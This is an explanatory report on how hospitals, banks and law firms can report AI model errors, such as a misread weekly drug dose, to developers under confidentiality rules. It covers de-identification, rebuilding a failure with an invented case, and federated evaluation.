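In a lawsuit, a confidential document that a model misreads often comes from the other side. Courts commonly issue protective orders that limit who may see such documents and restrict their use to that case. Many orders let outside suppliers see the documents if the suppliers are helping with the case and agree in writing to the restrictions. That could cover a vendor investigating a faulty summary that the lawyers need, but it would not cover a developer who wants to improve its model.

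The client can't waive this restriction, because it protects the opponent. The firm would need the opponent's agreement or the judge's permission, and the judge could punish it for disclosing the document without either. Errors in court filings are much easier to report because the filings are usually public, and databases already collect the citations that AI tools have invented.

### A misread contract clause

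In another invented case, a law firm's client is secretly negotiating to buy a manufacturer, and a model summarises the manufacturer's 300 supply contracts. One contract prevents the supplier from ending the agreement after a "permitted sale" of the manufacturer. Forty pages earlier, the contract defines that term to exclude any sale to the supplier's competitors. The model misses the definition and writes that the supplier can't end the agreement after a sale. In fact it could, because the client competes with the supplier. A junior lawyer notices the error before the client signs, so it is a near miss.

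The contract is not privileged, because two companies negotiated it. The junior lawyer's note on what it means for the client is probably privileged, because it is legal advice. Rule 1.6 covers both documents. The client will also have signed a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer, so the client's consent may not be enough for the firm to share the contract.

Removing the names may not protect the client. Someone who knows the industry might identify the deal from the product, the date and the fact that the buyer competes with a supplier. The firm could remove those details too, but heavy cuts might also bring the clause closer to its definition, and the distance between them may be what confused the model.

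Law firms have a good alternative that hospitals lack, because US listed companies publish many of their important contracts with their financial filings. The lawyer could look for an old contract from another industry with a similar clause that relies on a definition many pages away, and ask the model to summarise it 100 times. If 20 of the summaries contained the error, the firm could send the developer the public contract, the prompt and the correct reading. None of this would reveal the deal or the advice the client received about it. The search might take several hours, and the firm could hardly bill the client for that time.

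If no public contract reproduced the error, the firm could write one that did. It could also ask its vendor to look at the original, if the confidentiality agreement allowed suppliers to see documents for the purposes of the deal. The vendor could then try to tell the developer about the fault in general terms, for example that the model ignores definitions far from the clause that uses them.

### How banks and law firms compare with hospitals

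| | Hospital | Bank | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can consent to sharing the real case? | The patient | The customer, for account information; no customer can consent to disclosure of a SAR | The client, but sometimes also the other party or the court |
| Does removing names help? | Often, though details of an illness may still identify someone | Yes, for account information; a bank must still not reveal a SAR | Often not, because the deal may identify the client |
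| Is there an exception for reporting product defects? | Yes, for products that the FDA regulates | No, though the fraud exception covers some failures | No |

Consent is simpler in health care than in banking or law. A bank can't ask a customer for permission to mention a suspicious activity report (SAR), because asking would reveal that the report exists. A law firm's client can give permission, but sharing privileged advice with the developer may still waive the privilege.

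The lack of an exception for product defects matters less to banks than to law firms, because banks are already allowed to share most of the underlying facts. Federal regulators can also add exceptions to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley privacy rules. An exception for lawyers would be much harder to create, because state courts generally set lawyers' professional rules and each state would have to adopt it separately. It also would not release a client from a confidentiality agreement with another company.

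## Can identities be removed without removing the fault?

A hospital can usually remove a patient's identity from a transcript and keep the weekly-dose error, because drug names and dosing frequencies aren't identifiers. Other faults depend on details the hospital has to remove, such as a date, an advanced age or a name. Automated tools also miss some identifiers. When removal fails, the hospital can invent a consultation that triggers the same error.

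### HIPAA's two methods

Once a hospital has properly de-identified a record, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts how the record is used or disclosed, according to Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*. The Joint Commission and CHAI still advise hospitals to sign an agreement that forbids the recipient to re-identify anyone.

HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) covers two methods. Under one, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and must not actually know that the remaining information could identify the patient. The identifiers are names; places smaller than a state; dates (except the year) and ages over 89; phone and fax numbers; email, web and IP addresses; Social Security, medical record, insurance,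 account, licence, vehicle and device numbers; fingerprints and voiceprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert uses statistical or scientific methods to decide whether the risk of identification is very small, and documents the analysis. The expert can consider who will receive the record, so the result varies more.

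| Detail in a transcript | After Safe Harbor | After Expert Determination |
|---|---|---|
| "Methotrexate 15 mg once a week" | Stays | Stays |
| "Since 3 March 2026" | "Since 2026" | Possibly a shifted date |
| Age 67 | Stays | Stays, or becomes a range |
| Age 94 | "90 or older" | Depends on the other details |
| A rare disease | Usually stays | May become a broader category |
| The patient's town | The state, and often three digits of the postcode | Possibly a region |
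| A job or an unusual hobby | Often stays | May go |

Safe Harbor is the more practical choice for a single bad note. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) points out that it reduces the hospital's legal risk because the law sets the standard. Hiring an expert for each report would be excessive, although a hospital could ask one to approve a standard procedure for all its failure reports.

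### What automated tools miss

Researchers usually report a de-identification tool's recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its removals that were real identifiers. A tool with low precision deletes ordinary medical text, which may include the fault.

Three recent tests used real clinical text. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine tools on radiology and pathology records from an English hospital group. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used notes on children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) used nursing notes in which the original identifiers had been replaced with realistic substitutes. The software it tested runs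 on a single workstation, so a hospital doesn't have to send the text elsewhere to remove identifiers.

| Test | Text | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | 3,650 records | Microsoft's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| Palacios and colleagues | 100 notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a basic prompt | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Burkin | 1,307 notes | Gemma 4 with fixed rules and a clinical name detector | 98.9% | About 54% |

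Burkin's software had the best recall in the table, but nearly half of what it removed was not an identifier. A more cautious version reached 83.2% precision but found only 96.5% of the identifiers. The figures also depend on the text. On 494 hospital discharge summaries with invented identifiers, the version with the higher recall found 95.3%, and it missed about one in nine of the names that had no label such as "Dr" to mark them.

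Many of the identifiers that tools miss are local expressions. One tool in the English test initially found only 24% of phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. After retraining on local examples, it found 99% of them, but the share of names it found fell from 98% to 79%. In Texas, 61 of Sonnet's 211 misses were terms such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of a building. When Palacios and colleagues listed these kinds of term in the prompt, those misses fell to 13.

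People overlook such terms too. The language models in the Texas study removed 414 details that the human annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them agreed that all 49 were identifying. The researchers then corrected the annotations on the ten notes with the most disagreement, and Sonnet's recall on those notes, with the basic prompt, dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%. The drop would be smaller on typical notes, but it is still a good reason to distrust very high scores. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) also warns that the near-perfect results in this field are hard to reproduce.

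Average recall can also hide failures on the names that matter most, those of patients. Of the 6,901 names in the English records, only 31 belonged to patients, and almost all the rest belonged to health-care staff. A tool could miss all 31 and still have a recall above 99% for names.

### Eighty notes at 99% recall

Suppose the forty hospitals in the weekly-dose example run all 80 faulty notes through a tool that removes 99% of identifiers, and each note contains 12. If misses are independent, the tool removes all 12 identifiers from a note with probability 0.99^12, or about 0.89, so about 9 of the 80 notes would still contain at least one.

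Real misses are not independent, because a tool that doesn't recognise a hospital's abbreviation will probably miss it every time. The ten or so missed identifiers might therefore all be in two or three notes. The length of the notes matters more. At the Texas notes' average of 53 identifiers each, about 33 of the 80 notes would still contain an identifier at 99% recall. With 12 identifiers per note but 96% recall, about 31 would.

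Hospitals can do better than this because each has only two notes to check. If a staff member at each hospital read both notes and caught nine out of ten of the identifiers the tool missed, only about one of the 80 notes would still leak an identifier. Researchers with 200,000 notes can't check them all this way.

Recall counts all leftover identifiers equally, but some, such as a patient's sex, may not reveal who the patient is, while a date of birth is much more revealing. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether a language model could single out a person after each of 12 tools had cleaned a text. The model succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the US would share them. On average, it succeeded 44% of the time when the identifiers were in standard form and 69% when the text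 expressed them in unusual ways. The texts were invented and deliberately full of revealing details, so these rates are too high for ordinary notes.

### Re-identification from stripped text

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, from their medical notes. They collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients, removed obvious identifiers with a standard tool, and trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient, including sex, borough and type of insurance. They then searched a patient database for people who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact.

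That attack required a database of all the patients and thousands of notes with known answers, which an outsider would rarely have. But the model was a 2018 design that could not search the web, and a current AI agent might do much better.

Agents already do much better with people who have a public presence. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, since they had not tried to hide. The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists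 from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify the people behind 822 invented interviews about work, each based on a real Reddit user. The five strongest set-ups identified 47–48% of the people. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. Replacing the details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average identification rate.

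Most patients have no web page that lists their medicines, so a clinical note is probably harder to trace than an interview about someone's career. A scribe's transcript is somewhere in between, because patients talk about their jobs, children and holidays, and the finished note leaves most of that out. A hospital that sends a transcript should cut the small talk if the error remains without it. A language model can help find revealing details, but *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records* found that many of the details flagged posed no real risk.

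### How realistic is the attacker?

Defenders of de-identification reply that these experiments assume an unusually determined attacker with free access to the text. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Only one of the six was on data that met a recognised standard, and it identified about 1 person in 7,700. Ford and colleagues also know of no UK patient harmed by the sharing of health data for research.

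Their case rests largely on secure research environments, where approved researchers work on the hospital's or data custodian's system, can't bring in other data without permission, and can take out only results that staff have checked. An attacker would have to get through all of these controls and then find something revealing in the text.

A failure report that a hospital sends to a developer loses most of this protection. The developer's engineers have little reason to try to identify a patient, and a contract can forbid it, so the immediate risk is low. The risk rises if the developer suffers a data breach, keeps the transcript for years or trains a model on it. A public incident database is riskier, because anyone can run an agent on every entry to look for patients. A hospital could reasonably send a carefully cleaned transcript to an engineer under contract and still refuse to publish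 it.

### Coded records in the European Union

In the EU, a transcript that replaces the patient's name with a code is pseudonymised, and the hospital that holds the key must still treat it as personal data. Whether a developer without the key must do the same was less clear until 4 September 2025, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments after the bank's collapse in 2017. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

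The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. They remain personal for the organisation with the key, which must tell people about likely recipients when it collects their data. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these define personal data as the GDPR does.

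An EU hospital that sends a coded transcript therefore still needs a legal ground for the disclosure and must inform its patients. The GDPR may not apply to the developer for that transcript, but only if the developer cannot find out who the patient is. A developer that still has the original consultation in its 30-day logs could identify the patient by matching the two texts word for word. One with a capable search agent might identify the patient from their job and home town.

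In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Parliament and the Council would have to agree to the change.

### Faults that disappear with the identifiers

Dates are the detail most often lost. Suppose a model miscalculates the time between two prescriptions. Safe Harbor leaves only the years, so an engineer can't see the mistake. An expert might allow the hospital to shift every date by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals, and a shift of whole weeks also preserves the weekdays. But if the model makes the mistake only when the interval crosses the end of February, shifting the dates to May will hide it.

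Removing a very old patient's exact age or a rare diagnosis can also remove the fault. A model might get a dose based on kidney function wrong for a 94-year-old but right when the age is given as "90 or older". It might confuse a rare disease with a more common one that has a similar name, and that error will disappear if an expert changes the diagnosis to "a rare blood disorder".

A patient's name can itself cause a fault. If a model wrongly records that a patient called Mr Parkinson has Parkinson's disease, any tool that changes his name will remove the fault. Many diseases and fractures are also named after people, so a tool may delete a diagnosis as if it were a patient's name. In the English test, some small language models from 2024 deleted diagnoses, and one added an injury that was not in the record. An engineer who received the altered record would be investigating an error made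 by the de-identification tool.

Realistic substitutes are generally better than blanks such as "[NAME]". They keep the text natural, so the model is more likely to behave as it did before, and they conceal any real identifier the tool has missed. They may also be harder to reverse. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial with 100 messages in which Claude tried to recover the original details. It recovered none from the messages with substitutes and 1.53% from those with blanks.

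However, if a tool always replaces a patient's name with the same invented one, a single missed occurrence of the real name can help an attacker connect the two, as *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* explains. Using a different invented name each time avoids this, but the model may then treat one patient as several people.

The weekly-dose error should still occur after most of these changes. The main danger is that a tool will mistake "every Monday" for a date and remove it. Burkin added a rule to keep weekdays, since Safe Harbor permits them when they stand alone. The hospital can check by running the original and the cleaned transcript through the model 200 times each. If the error appears 14 times with the original and 12 with the cleaned version, the report is still useful. If it never appears with the cleaned version, the tool has probably removed whatever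 triggers the error.

### Rebuilding the failure with an invented patient

When cleaning removes the fault or leaves too much of the patient, the hospital can build a new case that contains only what triggers the error. Programmers routinely reduce a faulty input in this way before they report a bug. For the weekly-dose error, the hospital or its vendor would work through these steps on a system that may hold patient data:

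1. Run the real transcript repeatedly with the same model version, instructions and settings, and count the errors.
2. Delete one passage and run it again. If the error still appears, leave the passage out. Otherwise, put it back.
3. Continue until every remaining passage seems necessary, then describe the trigger in general terms, for example "one weekly drug in a list of nine".
4. Write a new consultation from that description, with a different patient, different drugs where possible and no sentence from the original.
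5. Write a second version without the suspected trigger, such as one with only three drugs.
6. Ask someone who knows the real case to look for anything recognisable, then send both versions with the counts and the correct answer.

The two versions help confirm that the hospital has found the trigger. If the model writes "daily" 14 times in 200 runs with nine drugs and never in 200 runs with three, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The hospital should also cut the list in the real transcript to three drugs. If that stops the error too, the invented case probably has the same cause.

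If the hospital has kept the original transcript, it can run that transcript on the developer's changed model and tell the developer whether the error is gone. This is the best confirmation, and it tests the repair on a real case without the developer seeing it.

An invented case also solves the problems with age, rare diseases and names. The hospital can write about a fictional 94-year-old or a fictional Mr Parkinson because those details no longer describe its patient.

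Little published evidence shows how often this works for clinical language models, but Burkin used a related method while developing the de-identification software. Burkin reviewed the software's mistakes on real notes locally, described them to an AI assistant through fictional examples, and had the assistant write forty fictional notes for the software's instructions. In one comparison, these notes raised precision from 76.9% to 83.8%, while recall stayed at 95.9%. Invented cases can therefore convey useful information about real failures. However, the forty notes began as examples of identifiers the software had missed, and they reduced false alarms but not misses.

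### When an invented case fails

Rare, random errors take many runs to reproduce. If the real transcript triggers the error in 7% of runs, testing thirty cuts with about 40 runs each would take 1,200 runs. If the error appears only once in 1,000 runs, testing them would take about 90,000. The hospital also has to be able to run the vendor's complete product, since the model alone may behave differently.

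Some causes are not in the text. A fault in the developer's servers may be gone by the time the hospital investigates. If the speech recogniser mistranscribed "weekly" because of a patient's accent or a noisy room, a typed version of the consultation will not reproduce the error. The recording might, but voiceprints are on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers, and an actor who reads the same words may not sound similar enough to reproduce it.

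An invented case can also mislead the developer. Two different faults might both make the model write "daily", and the hospital may have reproduced the wrong one. Invented consultations also tend to be tidier than real ones, with fewer interruptions and half-finished sentences. *Measuring the gap* notes that text written by language models can contain errors, and that real notes annotated by people are often still better for training de-identification tools. If a developer repairs a model using only tidy examples, the fault may persist in real clinics.

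### Contracts and bank records

Legal documents are harder to clean because the secret is often a deal rather than a person's identity. Lawyers have no equivalent of Safe Harbor, and a tool that finds names and phone numbers will not recognise the terms that identify a deal. If the contract later becomes public, anyone can find it by searching for a distinctive sentence. In a long contract that mentions the parties 500 times, a tool with 99% recall would also miss about five mentions, and its chance of removing them all would be below 1%.

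The identifying terms may also be part of the fault. In the misread supply contract, the model overlooked a definition that excluded sales to the supplier's competitors. Whoever redacts the contract has to replace the companies' names consistently and preserve who competes with whom, or the clause's meaning will change. A public or invented contract is therefore usually better than a redacted one.

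Customers may still be recognisable in bank records after the bank has removed their names and account numbers. Wen and Li cite earlier research that singled out people in credit card data from a few purchases. Making the amounts less precise would reduce that risk, but it could also remove the evidence of the fault. If the bank rounded the shop owner's deposits to the nearest thousand dollars, $9,800 would become $10,000, and an engineer could no longer see that every deposit had been kept just below the reporting limit.

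## Can a developer test its model without the data leaving the deployer?

A developer can send its test to hospitals instead of asking them for transcripts. In federated evaluation, each hospital runs the same test on its own records and returns only a score. This works well for measuring how often a known fault occurs and checking whether a repair has worked, but it gives engineers little help in finding out why the model fails, because they never see the individual cases.

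### How federated evaluation works

To measure the weekly-dose error, the developer and the forty hospitals would go through these steps:

1. They agree on a task and a measure. The task is to draft a note from a consultation with a patient who takes a weekly drug, and the measure is the share of drafts that give the wrong frequency.
2. Each hospital collects suitable transcripts, puts them in a common format and records the correct frequency for each drug.
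3. The developer sends each hospital the model, or a way to call it, and a program that calculates the score.
4. Each hospital runs the model on its transcripts, and the program compares the drafts with the correct answers.
5. Hospital staff check the results file and send back two numbers, such as 2 errors in 2,000 notes.
6. A coordinator adds up the numbers and passes them to the developer.

Federated training also leaves the records at each hospital, but each hospital trains a copy of the model on them and sends back the changes to its weights. A central server averages those changes into a new model and sends it out for another round. The risk to patients is higher than in evaluation, because weight changes carry far more information than scores. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, say the difference is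 orders of magnitude. They add that an evaluation can run without a network connection, which makes it easier for a hospital to see what it is about to send.

### MedPerf and the brain tumour study

MedPerf is an open platform for federated evaluation, designed by the non-profit MLCommons with companies, universities and hospitals. A committee defines the test and supplies software packages that prepare the data, run an example model and calculate the score. Developers submit their own models as packages too. Each hospital labels its data, downloads the packages, reviews the model for safety and runs it. The MedPerf server coordinates the work but stores no patient data, and it receives a score only if the hospital approves the upload.

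Hospitals often spend months negotiating an agreement to share data. Karargyris and colleagues hope to shorten these negotiations with standard terms, which could, for example, forbid a hospital from reverse-engineering the model.

The platform's main real-world test was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans, with 2,625 test cases at 32 institutions on six continents. The main score was twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two outlines, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Experts who outline the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other.

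The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions. But scores were lower at several others, and the model failed badly on individual cases even at some institutions with good medians. Among the leading models, scores varied much more between hospitals than between models. A developer who had tested at two or three hospitals could easily have missed this.

The software took several weeks to set up. Each institution had different computers, and the organisers fixed problems remotely through log files, emails and video calls. Even so, five institutions could run only some of the models. Computing time was a smaller problem, since running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

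### Language models

Tests on real records matter for language models too. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that leading models scored about 92 on medical exams, but the best reached only 44.8% on BRIDGE. Mass General Brigham built that benchmark from health records, case reports and consultations. BRIDGE also sets different tasks from the exams, so the use of real records may not explain the whole gap.

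Published work on language models across several hospitals seems to focus on training. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) presents a way to adapt a model at several institutions without pooling their data. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that predict events in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts words. It notes that models trained at one institution often perform worse at another, which is a good reason to test at many sites even without training there.

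*MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for medical language models, provides part of what such a test needs. Its platform can send test questions to a hosted model, or let users download the questions, run a model in their own secure environment and upload its answers. The correct answers stay on the platform's server so that developers can't tune their models to them, but the questions do leave the server. In the weekly-dose test, the questions are patients' consultations, so they would have to stay at the hospital along with the correct answers.

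### Sentinel, a precedent from drug safety

The FDA uses a similar arrangement to study the side effects of drugs. In 2007, Congress required the agency to build a system that actively looks for risks in products already on the market, and the resulting Sentinel System reached full scale in 2016. The data stay with insurers and health-care organisations, known as Data Partners.

Each partner first converts its data to a common format. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's operations centre writes one program and sends it to the partners. They run it behind their own firewalls and return de-identified results. The FDA has no direct access to the underlying records, according to FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. Drug companies can query part of the network in a similar way, through a foundation linked to the agency.

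As of April 2024, Sentinel was collecting new data on 128.7 million people, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The common format makes this scale possible, but it needs regular upkeep. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that whenever a partner adds data, a program checks for missing values and contradictions between tables, and then staff compare the new data with the previous delivery. MedPerf has no such common format. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which compares several platforms, notes that each MedPerf benchmark needs its own program to prepare the data.

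One Sentinel study closely resembles what a developer would want to do with a single bad note. The FDA read a published report of an infant who developed severe low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. It then used Sentinel to estimate how often this happened to children on beta-blockers. Based on that estimate and evidence from other sources, it approved new warnings on the labels.

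Sentinel seems to have been more useful for investigating suspected problems than for finding new ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA used it to evaluate 11 safety signals that emerged after drugs were approved. Its routine searches for unsuspected side effects have produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial review. Federated evaluation is probably also less useful for finding failures that the developer doesn't already suspect.

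The FDA sometimes needs more than counts. Insurance claims lack clinical detail, so for a review of the antipsychotic clozapine, Sentinel also examined the medical records of patients whose white blood cell counts had fallen. For the weekly-dose error, claims might show that a patient received too much methotrexate, but they wouldn't normally show that an AI scribe had drafted the note.

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) doubt that Sentinel could simply take on AI devices. How well an AI device performs depends heavily on how each hospital uses it and on the hospital's patients, so they expect some devices will need a system designed around the product. They still consider Sentinel's distributed design a valuable model.

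### What forty hospitals add

A score from one hospital gives only a rough estimate of how often a rare fault occurs. If a hospital finds 2 errors in 2,000 notes, its best estimate is 10 errors per 10,000 notes, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. A 95% interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the count.

For small counts, the calculation starts from the average number of errors the hospital should expect. If that average were 0.24, the hospital would see two or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 7.2, the hospital would see two or fewer just as rarely. Dividing both averages by 2,000 notes gives an interval of about 1 to 36 errors per 10,000 notes. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

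| Notes checked | Errors | Estimate per 10,000 | 95% interval per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 2,000 notes | 2 | 10 | 1 to 36 |
| Forty hospitals, 200 notes each | 8 | 10 | 4 to 20 |
| Forty hospitals, 2,000 notes each | 80 | 10 | 8 to 12 |

In the weekly-dose example, people make the same mistake in 5 notes per 10,000. Only the interval in the last row excludes that rate, so only the full test shows that the model does worse than people. But the developer might not need all forty hospitals. If six hospitals together found 12 errors in 12,000 notes, the interval would start just above 5 per 10,000. A careful developer would recruit more than six, because six might by chance find only eight or nine errors.

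The second row shows why the amount of checking matters as much as the number of hospitals. A pharmacist can manage 200 notes at each hospital, but the resulting 8,000 notes across forty hospitals are still too few to answer the question.

### Faults that an average hides

The combined interval assumes that the error is about equally common everywhere. Suppose one hospital has an unusual template and finds 40 errors in its 2,000 notes, while the other 39 hospitals find one each. The total is 79 errors in 80,000 notes, almost the same as before. But at 39 hospitals the model does no worse than people, and at the other it fails in 2% of notes. A developer who saw only the total would look for a general fault in the model, and the hospital with a serious problem would get no warning.

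Separate scores for each hospital would reveal this, but not a fault that affects a small group of patients everywhere. Suppose that 40 of each hospital's 2,000 notes come from consultations with an interpreter, and that the model gets the frequency wrong in 2 of those 40 and in none of the others. Every hospital reports 2 errors in 2,000 notes, so the sites look identical. Only a separate count for consultations with an interpreter would reveal the fault, with 80 errors in 1,600 notes across all the hospitals, a rate of 5%.

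A breakdown by hospital has to be built into the test before it runs, and it makes the numbers more sensitive. Someone can infer more about the patients from a count of 2 among 40 at a named hospital than from a count of 2 among 2,000. Hospitals could hide their individual counts with secure aggregation or add noise to them, but both make it harder to see which hospital has the problem.

Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that this conflict is built into federated systems. They write about training in which each site adapts a large model to its own data and a server averages the changes. The privacy rules that protect each site also keep the server from seeing how the model behaves there, and a failure at a few small sites barely changes the average. The paper describes six kinds of failure that can stay hidden this way, including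 growing bias and the gradual loss of safety training.

Oh and Bui ran no experiments, so their paper does not show how often this happens. They reviewed twelve benchmarks. The federated ones mostly measured system performance rather than the model's behaviour, while the centralised ones measured behaviour but needed direct access to the model. None combined federated testing with a focus on behaviour. Oh and Bui acknowledge that their ratings rest partly on their own judgement. But an average across forty hospitals can hide one unusual hospital in evaluation as much as in training.

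### Who writes the correct answers?

Each hospital has to supply the reference answers for its own cases, because nobody else may see its records. Zenk and colleagues found that these answers can be wrong. After the tumour study, 16 institutions were able to share 1,201 cases with the organisers. One organiser inspected the experts' outlines and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), such as empty outlines or blood marked as tumour. Excluding those cases did not change the results significantly, perhaps because the models had learned from training data with the same errors.

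A test for a rare fault needs much more accurate reference answers. If 1% of a hospital's reference answers are wrong, the program will report about 20 false errors in 2,000 notes alongside the 2 real ones. Somebody at the hospital would have to check every disagreement before sending the score. Zenk and colleagues found that disagreement with a strong model helps find bad answers but misses many. The fifth of cases with the lowest scores contained just over half of the major errors.

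If the signed notes were used as the correct answers, any mistake that a doctor had missed would count as correct. A safer answer key would come from the transcript or from a pharmacist who had not seen the draft. The tumour study carried a similar risk, because many of its experts worked by correcting outlines that earlier models had drawn.

A second language model could grade the notes inside the hospital. This would save a lot of reading, but the grader's mistakes distort the estimated error rate more as errors get rarer. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real errors, wrongly flags 1% of correct notes, and flags 1.09% of notes in total. These figures imply a true error rate of 10 per 10,000 notes. But if the hospital slightly underestimated the false-alarm rate at 0.9%, the same calculation would give 21 per 10,000. Using the grader at forty hospitals would not help, since it would probably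 make the same mistakes at all of them. The grader is therefore best used to choose which notes a pharmacist reads.

Banks could run similar tests on money-laundering alerts, because they have thousands of them, many with a reviewer's decision. A careful bank would score the model against those decisions rather than against its suspicious activity reports, since a score based on the reports would reveal information about them. Law firms would find testing harder because they have fewer comparable documents, and two good lawyers may disagree about what a clause means.

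### Protecting the model

In the tumour study, the hospitals received the models. Developers of leading language models are unlikely to allow this, because anyone who copied the weights could use the model without paying for it and might be able to extract some of its training data. The largest models also need far more computing power than most hospitals have.

Secure hardware could protect both the developer's model and the hospital's data. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. The processor also issues a signed statement identifying the program that is running. The hospital could then run the model without seeing its weights, and the developer would receive only the score. The hospital would still need to inspect the scoring program or limit its output to a few numbers,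 because a badly written program could put patients' details in the results file.

In work on medical benchmarks, trusted execution environments are still proposed more than they are used. In 2023, Karargyris and colleagues listed them among the techniques that developers and hospitals could apply themselves, and said that later versions of MedPerf would make such techniques easier to use. Coleman and Pencina also suggest them, which they call confidential computing, but do not report trying them.

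The simpler option is to leave the model where it is and let each hospital call it through an API. Karargyris and colleagues planned for this and thought that services with HIPAA guarantees would make the approach easier to adopt. The consultations would leave the hospital during the test, so this is federated evaluation only in a loose sense. But a hospital that uses an AI scribe already sends its consultations to a hosted model every day, and running them again under the same terms adds little risk. Zero data retention would also keep the test questions out of the developer's logs, where they might reveal the test's contents.

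### Periodic revalidation

Coleman and Pencina propose routine testing of some AI medical devices after installation. With the hospital's approval, the manufacturer would test the installed device after one, three, six and twelve months of use, and then once a year. This schedule would reveal unstable devices early and soon require little attention to stable ones. The hospital would see all the results.

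By default, the manufacturer would reuse the test data it prepared for the FDA's original review. That would keep the cost low, because the correct answers already exist and no patient's record is involved. If a hospital added its own cases, access controls in the software would prevent the manufacturer from seeing the patients' data and the hospital from seeing the device's code. Hospitals could then pool their results in a shared registry, which would help the manufacturer tell a general fault from a local one.

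The default test would probably miss the weekly-dose error. It shows whether a device still performs as it did when the FDA reviewed it, so any fault the original test missed would be missed again each time. To catch the error, the hospitals would have to add consultations involving weekly drugs to the test, which means more work and brings back the problem of who writes the answers. Coleman and Pencina point out that the FDA does not currently review ambient voice tools, which leaves many scribes with no original test to repeat.

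They intend revalidation mainly for devices that keep learning from new data. For devices whose design makes their output unpredictable, such as those built on language models, they recommend continuously monitoring real use, including counting plausible but false statements. Monitoring suits an AI scribe better than revalidation does, but it depends on someone at the hospital noticing the errors.

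### What can the developer repair without a case?

In the tumour study, Zenk and colleagues could see from the scores which hospitals had problems, but the scores explained little about the causes. They identified the typical mistakes by looking at scans that the organisers already held, and found, for example, that the best model had mislabelled signs of another disease as swelling around the tumour. For most of the other cases, they had neither the images nor enough background information, often because of privacy. They conclude that finding the source of a failure requires such details.

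But a well-designed test can return more than one number. An engineer who suspects that the model makes more errors on long drug lists could ask the hospitals to count errors by list length. Here is an invented example of the combined result.

| Drugs in the consultation | Notes | Errors | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 40,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 30,000 | 16 | 5 |
| 9 or more | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |

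The engineer could now make up a consultation with nine drugs and try to reproduce the error without seeing a patient's record. If that failed, the developer could send a second test that removed drugs from the real transcripts one at a time. Each round would need new approvals at forty hospitals and might take weeks, whereas an engineer with one real transcript could run the same test in an afternoon.

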